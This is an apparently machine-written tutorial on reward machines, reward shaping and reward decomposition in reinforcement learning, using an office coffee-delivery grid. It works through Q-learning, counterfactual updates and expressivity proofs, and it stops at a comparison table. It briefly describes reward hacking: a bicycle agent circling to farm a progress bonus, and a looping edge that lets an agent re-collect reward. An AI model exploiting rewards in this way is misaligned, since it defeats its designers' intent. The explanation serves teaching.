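# Reward machines, reward shaping and reward decomposition in reinforcement learning: how they work and where they fail

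## Rewards, policies and three ways to expose structure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Engineers have used it to train game players such as AlphaGo, robot controllers and large language models. At every step the agent acts, the environment changes, and a reward function returns a number. This number is usually the only feedback the agent gets on how it is doing. The agent can't tell from a reward of 0 whether it is halfway through its task or hasn't started, or from a reward of 1 what earned it.

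The designer of a reward normally knows much more about it than the learner does. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out that someone has to program the reward function, even for a physical robot, because agents do not perceive rewards in the world. There is therefore little reason to hide the function's workings from the learner. A reward machine tracks the stage the task has reached, a shaping reward marks progress, and a decomposed reward separates the different things the designer wants.

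### States, actions and returns

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function r(s, a, s′) for moving from s to s′ by action a, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent observes its state and the rewards it collects, but it cannot look up r or p. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

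The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one full attempt at the task), with later rewards multiplied by powers of γ.

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the fourth step adds 0.9³ = 0.729 to the return, and the same reward on the sixth step adds only 0.59. So even an agent rewarded only on completion gets a higher return by finishing sooner. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return from every state, and a task can have several.

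The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. For an optimal policy the Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, in which the sum runs over the possible next states and the maximum over the next actions:

Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Once these values are correct, an agent only has to take the highest-valued action in each state to act well.

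Q-learning estimates the values from experience. After each step the agent moves its old estimate some way towards a new one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. If the step ends the episode, the new estimate is r alone. The agent also has to try actions that look poor. A common rule for this is ε-greedy, which takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest current estimate. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning with a table, one stored number per state and action, converges to an optimal policy in the limit as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof doesn't guarantee that it converges quickly. Q-learning is also "off-policy", meaning it can learn from steps that another policy chose, and methods for reward machines rely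 heavily on this.

### The office coffee task

Toro Icarte and colleagues illustrate their ideas with a small office that researchers still use to test new methods. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) lay it out as a grid of 12 columns and 9 rows. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. It picks up coffee by stepping onto the coffee machine's square at (3, 6) and delivers it by stepping into the office at (4, 4). Delivery earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. Some squares hold decorations. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' version, stepping on a decoration breaks it and ends the episode with no reward.

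From (4, 6), the task takes four moves: left to the coffee machine, back right to (4, 6), down to (4, 5), and down into the office.

This route breaks the assumption in the decision process above that the reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on s, a and s′ of the present step. Suppose the state is the agent's position. The move from (4, 5) to (4, 4) then earns 1 if the agent has been to the coffee machine and 0 if it has not, so no function of position can reproduce the reward. A policy that depends only on position cannot express the route either, because the agent stands on (4, 6) twice and should go left the first time and down the second.

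One remedy is to add the missing fact to the state by hand. In the version of the grid in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), the agent observes both its position and whether it is holding coffee. This works when the designer can list in advance everything about the past that matters.

Even with the coffee in the state, the reward remains sparse. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, call rewards sparse when they give very little feedback along the way, typically one value for reaching the goal and the same constant for every other step. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes sparse rewards, which are rare, from delayed rewards, which arrive so long after the actions that earned them that the learner struggles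 to connect the two. The coffee task has both problems, and a few lines of arithmetic with Q-learning show their effects.

Suppose every Q-value starts at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Until the first delivery, the error in each update is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so no Q-value changes. The agent doesn't even learn to avoid breaking a decoration, because the value of that move is 0, the same as every other move. With all actions tied, the agent moves at random. From (4, 6), it makes the four correct moves in a row with probability 1/256, though it can also make a delivery by a longer route.

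The first success raises the value of only the last move, "down from (4, 5) with coffee", to 0.5. If the agent repeats the route, the value of the move before it rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Value spreads back one move per successful episode, so the opening move towards the coffee machine gets its first credit, about 0.046, in the fourth. A route of forty moves would need forty successes before its opening move got any credit, and each success would be hard to achieve.

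The difficulty of finding a reward through random exploration depends on how far away it is and on the consequences of a mistake. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) uses a chain of states with two actions in each. One action moves the agent a step along the chain, the other ends the episode, and only the last state has a reward. An agent that acts at random needs about a thousand episodes on average to make ten correct choices in a row, and about a million to make twenty. The office is easier because most wrong moves there only waste time, though a wrong move next to a decoration ends the episode, as it does in the chain.

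Simple learners can sometimes reach distant goals. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved that tasks earlier work had considered exponential become tractable with a small change, either penalizing each action or changing the initial Q-values. For example, if Q-values start at 0, a penalty of 1 per step pushes the value of each action the agent tries below that of untried actions, so a greedy agent keeps trying something new. The penalty carries no information about where the goal is. A more sophisticated reward should outperform this simple alternative before it is credited with solving the sparse-reward problem.

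### Three kinds of structure

A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment and changes state when certain events occur. The coffee task needs two working states, "no coffee yet" and "has coffee", plus an end state. Reaching the coffee machine moves the reward machine from the first state to the second, and arriving at the office earns a reward of 1 only in "has coffee". Position and machine state together determine the reward, so the designer makes the reward Markovian again by writing down the stages of the task. The stages also help the agent learn. If it walks into the office without coffee, it earns nothing, but a learner with access to the machine can use that experience to learn how to reach the office once it has coffee.

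A shaping reward is an extra reward for progress, which the designer adds to the task reward during training. In Bahrpeyma's description, the agent trains on the sum of the two, but its performance is measured by the task reward alone. The best-studied form uses a potential Φ, a number for each state that expresses how promising the state is, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. Ng, Harada and Russell set out conditions in 1999 under which this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. If every state without coffee has a potential of 0 and every state with coffee has a potential of 0.5, then with γ = 0.9 the agent gets an extra 0.45 when it picks up the coffee, so it no longer has to complete the whole task before any value in its table changes.

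Reward decomposition reports the parts of the total reward without changing the total. In the Farama Foundation's *four room* test environment, the agent crosses a grid of four rooms and collects blue squares, green triangles and red circles. The reward is a list of three numbers, one for each kind of item. A designer who wants a single number can take a weighted sum and easily change the weights. For example, weights of 1, 1 and −1 make red circles something to avoid without changing the three components. With those weights, a learner that receives only the sum cannot distinguish a step that collected a square from one that collected a triangle. If it receives the list instead, it can tell them apart and estimate the future return from each kind of item separately.

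Designers can combine these. Toro Icarte and colleagues, for instance, compute a potential automatically from the states of a reward machine.

### Two questions to ask of any added structure

Does the structure leave the best policy unchanged? And does it make that policy quicker to find?

A carelessly chosen bonus can change which policy is best. Bahrpeyma describes the standard cautionary example, in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent in 1998 to ride a simulated bicycle, with a bonus for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly without reaching the goal. "Quicker" learning here means learning in fewer steps in the environment, which are the scarce resource in most applications. It can still take more computing time, as Toro Icarte and colleagues report for their most sample-efficient methods.

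A reward can preserve the best policy and still slow learning. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this by comparing three rewards on a grid with one start and one goal. Each episode lasts 13 steps, just long enough to reach the goal without a detour.

If the only reward is 1 at the goal, an ε-greedy agent with four moves to choose from needs on the order of 4¹³, or 67 million, attempts. Another version places breadcrumbs at regular intervals along the shortest path, each worth 1/26 on the agent's first visit. The agent then learns quickly because it only has to reach the next breadcrumb by chance. In the last version, breadcrumbs of the same value lead away to the bottom left corner.

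The best policy in all three is to go to the goal, which is worth one point, because thirteen steps can collect at most thirteen crumbs, worth half a point together. But the agent with the misplaced crumbs learns to follow them into the corner and gets stuck there. Its learned values now favor returning to the trail, so it goes elsewhere only when ε-greedy selects a random move. At ε = 0.1, it makes a particular move against those values with probability 0.1/4, or 1 in 40, while an agent with no preferences would make the same move 1 time in 4. Dann and colleagues conclude that the agent would need exponentially many episodes to discover the goal.

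Replacing these ad hoc crumbs with a potential-based bonus would guarantee that the best policy stays the same, but learning could still be slow. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent on a 25 × 25 grid the ideal potential, which is the true value of each state under optimal play. The agent converged fast when its Q-values started at 0, but it had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1, even though the guarantee held in every run.

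Exposing structure can also speed up learning but lead to a worse policy. One method that Toro Icarte and colleagues tested on the office grid trains a separate small policy for each move between stages, to complete that move as soon as possible. It learned faster than their other methods at first but settled on a worse policy overall. If there are two coffee machines, the policy for fetching coffee takes the agent to the nearer one, even when using the farther one would make the whole trip to the office shorter.

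## Writing a task as a reward machine

To write a reward machine, the designer first lists the events in the environment that matter to the task. In the office environment, these are reaching the coffee machine, reaching the office and stepping on a decoration. The designer leaves out the agent's position because the environment state already contains it.

Next come the stages. The task needs a new stage wherever the same event should have different consequences from then on. The coffee task has two stages, u₀ before the agent has coffee and u₁ afterwards. The designer then draws the edges, each with a condition on the events, a next stage and a reward, and marks the terminal states, which end the episode. The coffee machine of Toro Icarte and colleagues looks like this as a table:

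| Stage | Condition | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee and no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | neither | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₁ | office and no decoration | end | 1 |
| u₁ | neither of these | u₁ | 0 |

The words "and no decoration" ensure that exactly one row applies at each step. They make no difference in this office, where no square holds two things, but they would matter on a map with squares that do.

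The last job is to run some sequences of events through the table by hand. Take three that start at (4, 6), with γ = 0.9:

- The agent moves left, right, down and down. It reaches the coffee machine on the first step, which moves the machine to u₁, and the office on the fourth, which earns 1. The return is 0.9³ = 0.729.
- The agent goes down to the office first, then back up for the coffee and down to the office again. Its first visit leaves the machine in u₀ and earns 0. Its second, on the eighth step, earns 1, for a return of 0.9⁷, or about 0.478.
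- The agent collects the coffee and then steps on a decoration. The episode ends with a return of 0.

It helps to include sequences that should fail or that try to collect a reward twice. If the designer had drawn the delivery edge from u₁ back to u₁ instead of to the end, all three traces would still begin correctly, but an agent could keep leaving and re-entering the office, earning 1 each time without fetching more coffee. For a robot that should deliver coffee all day, the edge should lead back to u₀, and the machine would have no success state.

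### The formal definition

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine over a set P of events, the environment's states S and its actions A. It consists of five things, ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one in which every episode starts.
- F is a set of terminal states, separate from U. It is empty for a task that never ends.
- δᵤ : U × 2ᴾ → U ∪ F is the transition function. Here 2ᴾ means the set of all subsets of P, so the input is the set of events that are true at this step.
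- δᵣ : U → [S × A × S → ℝ] is the reward function of the machine. It assigns to each machine state an ordinary reward function.

A labelling function L : S × A × S → 2ᴾ connects the machine to the environment. When action a takes the environment from s to s′, L returns the set of true events. The machine then moves from u to u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and the agent receives the reward δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′).

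The coffee machine is an example of a *simple* reward machine, which outputs a number instead of a function. Its reward function has the form δᵣ : U × 2ᴾ → ℝ. This is enough when the events determine the reward, but the full form helps when the reward within a stage depends on finer details. A designer might penalize a robot for its speed while it carries a full cup, but not when its hands are empty. The full form covers the simple one, because a designer can replace the number with a function that looks up the events and returns the corresponding number.

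### Why the reward is Markovian again

With the machine running, the agent observes the product state ⟨s, u⟩. Moving from (4, 5) into the office now always earns 1 in u₁ and 0 in u₀, and a policy can go left from (4, 6) in u₀ and down from the same cell in u₁.

The next product state depends only on the present one and the action:

p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

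All the randomness comes from the environment, and the machine responds to it deterministically. States, actions, transitions and rewards therefore form an ordinary Markov decision process, so any standard learning algorithm can run on it. Every policy has the same expected return in this process as in the environment with the machine attached. The state space is larger, however, and grows in proportion to the number of machine states. The 108 squares of the office become 216 product states, not counting the end state.

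### How much order to prescribe

The designer's main choice is how strictly to fix the order of the stages. Suppose the agent has to bring both coffee and mail to the office. A designer might set three stages in a fixed order: get the coffee, get the mail, go to the office. An agent that starts beside the mail room then has to walk past the mail, or pick it up without credit and come back for it later. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead use four stages before completion, for having neither item, only the coffee, only the mail, or both, so the agent can collect the two in whichever order is shorter.

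Convergence proofs don't protect against this mistake, because they guarantee the best policy only for the machine the designer wrote. That machine may rule out a better policy for the task.

*Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) builds the machine from all the plans for a task instead of choosing one. The designer describes the environment as a planning problem by listing the high-level actions, what each requires and what each changes. In CraftWorld, a grid world modeled on the game Minecraft, an agent can build a bridge from wood and iron at a factory, or from wood and grass at a toolshed. A planner finds both methods and every permissible order of the steps. The machine has a state for every partial sequence that could still lead to the goal, and the agent receives −1 per step until it reaches the goal.

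Varricchione and colleagues prove that, from every state, the optimal policy under this machine is at least as good as the optimal policy under a machine built from any single plan. The policy is also the fastest way to reach the goal in the environment itself if the planning description is "adequate", meaning that some fastest route passes through the milestones of one of the plans in a permitted order. If the designer forgets that grass can make a bridge, the planner won't find the grass route, and the machine will exclude it, as a hand-drawn one would.

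The experiments used three CraftWorld tasks, with ten maps of 41 × 41 squares for each task and 10 million training steps per agent. Agents with the permissive machine ended with higher rewards than the pooled results of agents with single-plan machines, but they converged more slowly in all three tasks because they had more to learn. On one map where the agent could finish with either gold or a gem, the permissive machine and the machine for the gem plan alone both led to 60-step solutions. The machine for reaching the gold by a rope bridge led to a 63-step solution, and the agent with the iron-bridge machine never learned to finish.

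So from that starting square, the permissive machine only matched the best single plan, but the designer didn't have to know which plan that was. On some maps, no single plan was best from every starting square. On one bridge map, for example, iron was quicker from the upper half and rope from the lower. A designer who knows that one order is best everywhere can prescribe it and save training time. Otherwise, fixing the order risks a worse final policy.

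### Tasks with many unordered parts

Reward machines get large when a task can be done in any order. With n errands, the machine needs a stage for each possible set of completed errands, which makes 2ⁿ stages. The coffee-and-mail machine has two errands and therefore four stages, while ten errands would need 1,024. The office grid has 108 squares with four moves each, so a table for ten errands would hold 108 × 1,024 × 4 = 442,368 Q-values.

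A careless construction produces many more states than the task needs. The permissive machines of Varricchione and colleagues store the sequence of steps so far, so "coffee then mail" and "mail then coffee" lead to different states even though the remaining task is the same. Ten errands followed by a trip to the office then take 9,864,101 working states. Merging states with the same errands left brings the number back to 1,024.

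Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, propose three kinds of reward machine for long tasks whose parts can be done in any order. Their running example is a delivery task in which the agent collects boxes one at a time and takes each to a station. A *numeric* reward machine has a variable that counts the boxes left, with conditions for "the count fell but some remain", "the count reached its goal" and "neither". It is easy to write because it needs only two working states for any number of boxes. However, it is no use for learning, because a single machine state covers many stages of the task. A program therefore expands it into an ordinary reward machine, and this expansion requires the variable to have a finite range.

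An *agenda* reward machine labels each state of the expanded machine with the subtasks still to do, and merges states with the same label. A *coupled* reward machine then splits each state that has several open subtasks into one state per subtask, and the agent occupies all of these at once. The agent learns one low-level policy for each subtask, such as "go to box 3", and reuses that policy whatever other subtasks remain. To choose the next subtask, it looks up, for each coupled state, the fewest steps it has needed so far to finish the whole task from there.

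In the ten-errand office, the low-level policies would need 10 × 108 × 4 = 4,320 Q-values instead of 442,368. The table of step counts still grows exponentially with the number of errands, and here has 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 entries, but its size is no longer multiplied by the number of grid squares.

Levina and colleagues tested the method on deliveries of two to eight boxes, coffee runs to two to six offices, and a continuous task of touching up to five moving balls. It converged fastest in all three. With ordinary machines, the learners exceeded their 16 GiB memory limit above five boxes. The moving balls also showed the danger of learning subtasks separately. An agent that got the same reward for each ball regardless of the episode's length settled on worse policies, because it wasn't rewarded for slowing down before one ball to be well placed for the next. Levina and colleagues prevent this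 by making the reward for a subtask depend on the length of the whole episode. They claim convergence to an optimal solution only for deterministic environments. Where moves have random results, the smallest recorded step count may just reflect a lucky run.

When parts of a task recur, a designer can write each part once. In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2023) let an edge of one machine call another, as a program calls a subroutine. In their version of CraftWorld, both a book and a map require paper, so the machines for "book" and "map" each call the machine for "paper". A stack records where to resume when the called machine finishes. No machine may call itself, directly or through other machines.

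Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that every hierarchy has an equivalent flat machine, so calls add no expressive power. But calls can make a task much shorter to write, because the flat machine can be exponentially larger. For example, suppose there are ten machines, where the lowest requires two events in a row and each of the others calls the one below it twice. With three states each, they have 30 states in total, while the flat version is a chain of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 events. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also report that agents converged faster with a handwritten hierarchy than with its flat equivalent. However, their method optimizes each call separately, so it can miss the best overall route, as the method that always went to the nearest coffee machine did.

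### Counting without a limit

All these machines have finitely many states, so they can make the reward depend on the past only through properties that regular expressions can describe. These include sequences, alternatives, loops and prohibitions such as "never step on a decoration". One machine state is enough for any Markovian reward.

A reward machine cannot count without an upper limit. Suppose the agent must collect all the mail, then make exactly one coffee per letter. If there can be more than 50 letters, a machine with 50 states will be in the same state after two different numbers of letters. From then on, it gives the same rewards for making coffee in both cases, even though the correct number of coffees differs.

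Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023), in *Counting Reward Automata*, add counters to the machine. Each edge can raise or lower a counter, and its condition can test whether a counter is zero. Formally, for k counters the transition function becomes

δ : U × (2ᴾ ∪ {ε}) × {0, 1}ᵏ → (U ∪ F) × ℤᵏ

where the k zeros and ones record which counters are at zero, the k whole numbers are the changes to the counters, and ε lets the machine move without reading an event.

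One example requires the agent to visit a square marked A some number of times, which varies between episodes, then B once, then C as often as it visited A. A machine with two working states and one counter can express this task. On the sequence A, A, B, C, C, the counter rises to 1 and then 2, stays at 2 while B moves the machine to its second state, then falls to 1 and then 0. At 0, the machine ends the episode with a reward of 1. Machines of this kind with two counters can simulate any computer program, so they can express any rule about the past that a program can check.

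In practice, counters help mainly by making the machine shorter. For a version of the mail-and-coffee task, Bester and colleagues needed three working states and two counters, whereas an ordinary reward machine grew with the maximum amount of mail it had to allow for. But the learner still has to distinguish the counter values. Bester and colleagues keep the number of product states finite by limiting episode length, which limits how high a counter can go. If episodes last at most 100 steps and counters rise by one at a time, two counters have about 10,000 combinations of values for each pairing of machine state and square.

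They do report faster learning with the counting automaton than with ordinary reward machines on a letter-sequence task. However, they used a separate ordinary machine for each count, each with its own policy to learn, while the counting automaton required only one policy for all counts. A single larger machine covering every count up to the limit would have been a closer comparison. On a task that needed no counting, the two approaches performed about equally.

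### What a single number per step cannot express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer who knows the environment completely can convey with a Markovian reward. They considered three ways to state a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). They proved that, for each one, there are tasks that no Markovian reward captures.

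One of their examples resembles XOR, "one or the other but not both". There are two states with the same two actions in each, and the acceptable policies choose different actions in the two states. Suppose the agent visits both states equally often whatever it does. Let x₁ and x₂ be what actions 1 and 2 contribute to the return in the first state, and y₁ and y₂ what they contribute in the second. The acceptable policies have values x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁, and the unacceptable ones have values x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂. Both pairs have the same sum. If both acceptable policies are optimal with value V, the values of the unacceptable ones also sum to 2V. Neither can exceed V, so both equal V and the unacceptable policies are optimal too.

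A reward machine removes this limit because it has memory. It can move to one stage after action 1 and another after action 2, then output 1 if the agent's choice in the other state differs. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes the same case, a ranking that ties the two mixed policies above the two uniform ones, among those that reward machines can express and Markovian rewards cannot. The restriction that Abel and colleagues proved, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes it, applies to rewards that are Markov on the same state space, and a reward machine enlarges that space.

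To test how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states, 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of these sets could not be expressed by any Markovian reward. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give a linear-programming algorithm that finds a suitable reward in polynomial time or reports that none exists. It needs a full model of the environment, so it is more useful for checking an idea on a toy version than for designing a real reward. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them.

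Another of their examples cannot be expressed with a reward machine either. Two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, and the designer accepts just one of them. Both policies produce the same events, so no record of events can distinguish them.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter standard, requiring the reward to rank all policies as the designer would. Some Markovian reward can always make a chosen deterministic policy optimal, but learners in complex environments seldom find the optimal policy, so it also matters how the reward ranks imperfect ones. Skalse and Abate examine attitudes to risk, combinations of several objectives, and tasks about what the agent could do. A reward machine's memory helps much more with some of these than with others.

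A risk-averse designer may prefer a sure reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference with a concave utility, such as the square root of the total reward. For an agent starting from zero, the sure option has utility √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble ½√11 ≈ 1.66, so the sure option is better. For an agent that has already collected 20, the utilities are √25 = 5 and ½(√31 + √20) ≈ 5.02, so the gamble is slightly better. The right choice therefore depends on past rewards, which a Markovian reward cannot take into account unless the state includes them. Skalse and Abate prove that for γ of at least 0.5, if two Markovian rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, one return equals the other times a positive constant, plus another constant. The square root of the total ranks trajectories in the same order as the total but is not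 related to it in this way, so it cannot be the return of a Markovian reward.

A machine that tracks the running total can make the rewards over an undiscounted episode add up to the square root of the final total by giving a reward of √(new total) − √(old total) at each step. An ordinary reward machine is enough if there are finitely many possible totals, though it may need many states.

Adding memory to the reward only sometimes helps when a task has several objectives. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markovian reward can reproduce a designer's ranking only if that ranking is equivalent to a weighted sum of the objectives, as in the four-room environment, where squares, triangles and circles each have a weight. Such a reward therefore can't represent a ranking that puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties, or one that maximizes whichever objective is doing worst.

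Suppose an agent can bring coffee to either the east office or the west office, once per episode, and the designer scores it by the average number of deliveries per episode to the worse-served office. Always going to the same office scores 0, while choosing by coin toss scores 0.5. But under any single reward, however much of the past it depends on, the expected return from tossing the coin is the average of the returns from always going east and always going west, so it can't be higher than both. If the agent instead makes many deliveries in an episode and the designer wants balance within each episode, a reward machine can count the deliveries to each office and reward the smaller total. For objectives that concern averages across episodes, Skalse and Abate point to algorithms that keep the rewards separate and optimize the combination directly.

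Skalse and Abate's remaining class is "modal" tasks, which concern what is possible as well as what happens, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". An agent violates this task if it goes through a door that locks behind it, even if it never tries to go back. For any one environment, a designer can write an ordinary reward that penalizes every state from which the agent can't return. But Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward expresses such a task across all environments, unless the task doesn't actually depend on what is possible.

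A record of past events doesn't solve this, because there may have been no sign that the door would lock. The designer could add an event called "no way back" to the machine, but the labelling function would then need information about which doors lock. Skalse and Abate object to building that information into a reward by hand, because much of the point of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks for environments the designer doesn't know.

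## Training an agent on a reward machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared three ways to train an agent on a finished reward machine, which differ in how much they use the machine's rules. The simplest runs a standard algorithm on the product states. Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) also works out what each step would have earned at every other stage. The hierarchical method trains a separate sub-policy for each edge of the machine.

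### Q-learning on product states

The agent keeps a table of Q-values Q(s, u, a), one for each environment state, machine state and action. After a step to s′ in which the machine outputs the reward r and moves to u′, the agent updates one entry:

Q(s, u, a) ← Q(s, u, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, u′, a′) − Q(s, u, a) ]

This is ordinary Q-learning with ⟨s, u⟩ in place of s, so the convergence proof carries over unchanged.

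This method learns nothing from experience gathered at the wrong stage. Suppose all Q-values start at 0, and the agent steps from (4, 5) down into the office without coffee. The reward and the best next value are both 0, so the Q-table doesn't change. The agent will have to find the way into the office again once it has coffee.

### Counterfactual experiences

The agent can do better because it has the machine's rules. After any real step from s to s′, it can ask what would have happened if the machine had been in some other state ū. The rules give the answer, a reward r̄ = δᵣ(ū)(s, a, s′) and a next machine state ū′ = δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′)). CRM does this for every non-terminal machine state and makes one update for each:

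Q(s, ū, a) ← Q(s, ū, a) + α [ r̄ + γ max Q(s′, ū′, a′) − Q(s, ū, a) ]

In the tabular algorithm of Toro Icarte and colleagues, this takes two extra lines of code. The step into the office without coffee now gives two training examples. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, they are:

| Machine state | Reward | Next machine state | Q-value of "down" at (4, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, no coffee yet (real) | 0 | u₀ | stays at 0 |
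| u₁, has coffee (counterfactual) | 1 | end | rises from 0 to 0.5 |

The next time the agent moves down from (4, 6) to (4, 5), still without coffee, the value of that move in u₁ rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. So when the agent picks up coffee and returns to (4, 6), it can already follow its Q-values to the office.

The task's opening move can even gain value before the first delivery. If the agent collects coffee and moves right to (4, 6), the value of that move in u₁ becomes about 0.101. If it then moves left, back to the coffee machine, the counterfactual example for u₀ gives the opening move a value of about 0.046. Ordinary Q-learning needed four deliveries to give the opening move the same credit.

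Tabular CRM converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Watkins and Dayan's proof that Q-learning converges requires each training example to be a fair sample of what the action does. A counterfactual example meets this requirement because the environment produces s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), which does not depend on the machine state, and the agent can compute the machine's deterministic response exactly. Q-learning is off-policy, so it doesn't matter that the agent chose its action while the machine was in a different state.

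The argument fails if the stage affects how the environment behaves. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with a simulated gene therapy. A patient's symptoms worsen with probability 0.75 per step until the agent has visited gene sites 1, 2, 1 and 4 in that order, and afterwards they improve with probability 0.75. An automaton tracks progress through the sequence. A step taken before the sequence is complete does not reliably predict how the patient will respond afterwards, so an agent may share it only among automaton states with the same transition probabilities, which here are the four states before completion.

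The same problem would arise in the office if carrying a full cup made the robot slip more often. Adding "holding coffee" to the environment state would make the examples valid again, but they would be useless to a tabular learner because they would describe an agent in u₁ that is not holding coffee, which never occurs. When using CRM, it is therefore better to leave facts that the machine already tracks out of the environment state, unless they change what actions do.

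### QRM and neural networks

CRM grew out of Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which Toro Icarte and colleagues published in 2018 along with reward machines themselves. QRM keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state and uses every real step to update all of them:

Qᵤ(s, a) ← Qᵤ(s, a) + α [ δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′) + γ max Qᵤ′(s′, a′) − Qᵤ(s, a) ], where u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′))

With tables, QRM and CRM make identical updates, because CRM's single table for all machine states is QRM's separate tables combined. They differ with neural networks, where QRM needs one network per machine state and CRM uses a single network that takes the machine state as an input. Some deep learners store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random batches from it. To use CRM with one, the programmer only has to add the counterfactual examples to the buffer.

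CRM and QRM performed comparably in a test with moving balls, but CRM needed a larger network. It used three layers of 1,024 units, while each of QRM's networks had six layers of 64 units. Neither method is guaranteed to converge when it uses deep Q-learning, which has no convergence guarantee itself.

### One sub-policy per edge

The hierarchical method splits the task into transitions between machine states, using the options framework. An option is a sub-policy with rules for when it may start and when it stops. Each edge from machine state u to v gets an option that can start whenever the machine is in u and stops when the machine leaves u. The machine for bringing both coffee and mail to the office has nine edges, not counting those for breaking decorations. Five lead from one machine state to another, such as "get coffee first" or "get mail first", and four are loops that stay in the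 same machine state. The designer can drop options that no good policy would need, as Toro Icarte and colleagues did with the loops and the edges for breaking decorations.

A high-level policy chooses among the options available in the present machine state, and the chosen option then controls the agent until it stops. The option for the edge from u to v learns from the machine's usual reward plus a bonus r⁺ if the machine moves to v, or a penalty r⁻ if it moves to some other stage. Its update is

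Qᵤᵥ(s, a) ← Qᵤᵥ(s, a) + α [ rᵤᵥ + γ max Qᵤᵥ(s′, a′) − Qᵤᵥ(s, a) ]

where rᵤᵥ is this adjusted reward. When the machine leaves u, the new estimate is rᵤᵥ alone. Every option learns from every real step, through the same counterfactual reasoning as in CRM.

The high-level policy learns only when an option stops. If the option ran for k steps, collected rewards r₀ to rₖ₋₁ from the machine and ended in ⟨s′, u′⟩, the update is

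Q(s, u, v) ← Q(s, u, v) + α [ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ max Q(s′, u′, v′) − Q(s, u, v) ]

The bonus gives the agent feedback at every stage, even if the task reward comes only at the end. The high-level policy also makes few decisions, so the method often finds a workable policy quickly.

Learning with options is not guaranteed to find the best policy, because each option's learning stops at the stage change. When an agent using CRM reaches the coffee, its new estimate includes γ max Q(s′, u₁, a′), the value of everything that follows from that coffee machine. The coffee option's estimate includes only its bonus, which is the same at every coffee machine.

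Suppose one coffee machine is 3 steps from the agent and another 12 steps from the office, while a second coffee machine is 5 steps from the agent and only 4 from the office. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 1, the returns are:

| Route | Return for the coffee option | Return for the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer coffee machine (3 + 12 steps) | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.23 |
| Farther coffee machine (5 + 4 steps) | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 | 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 |

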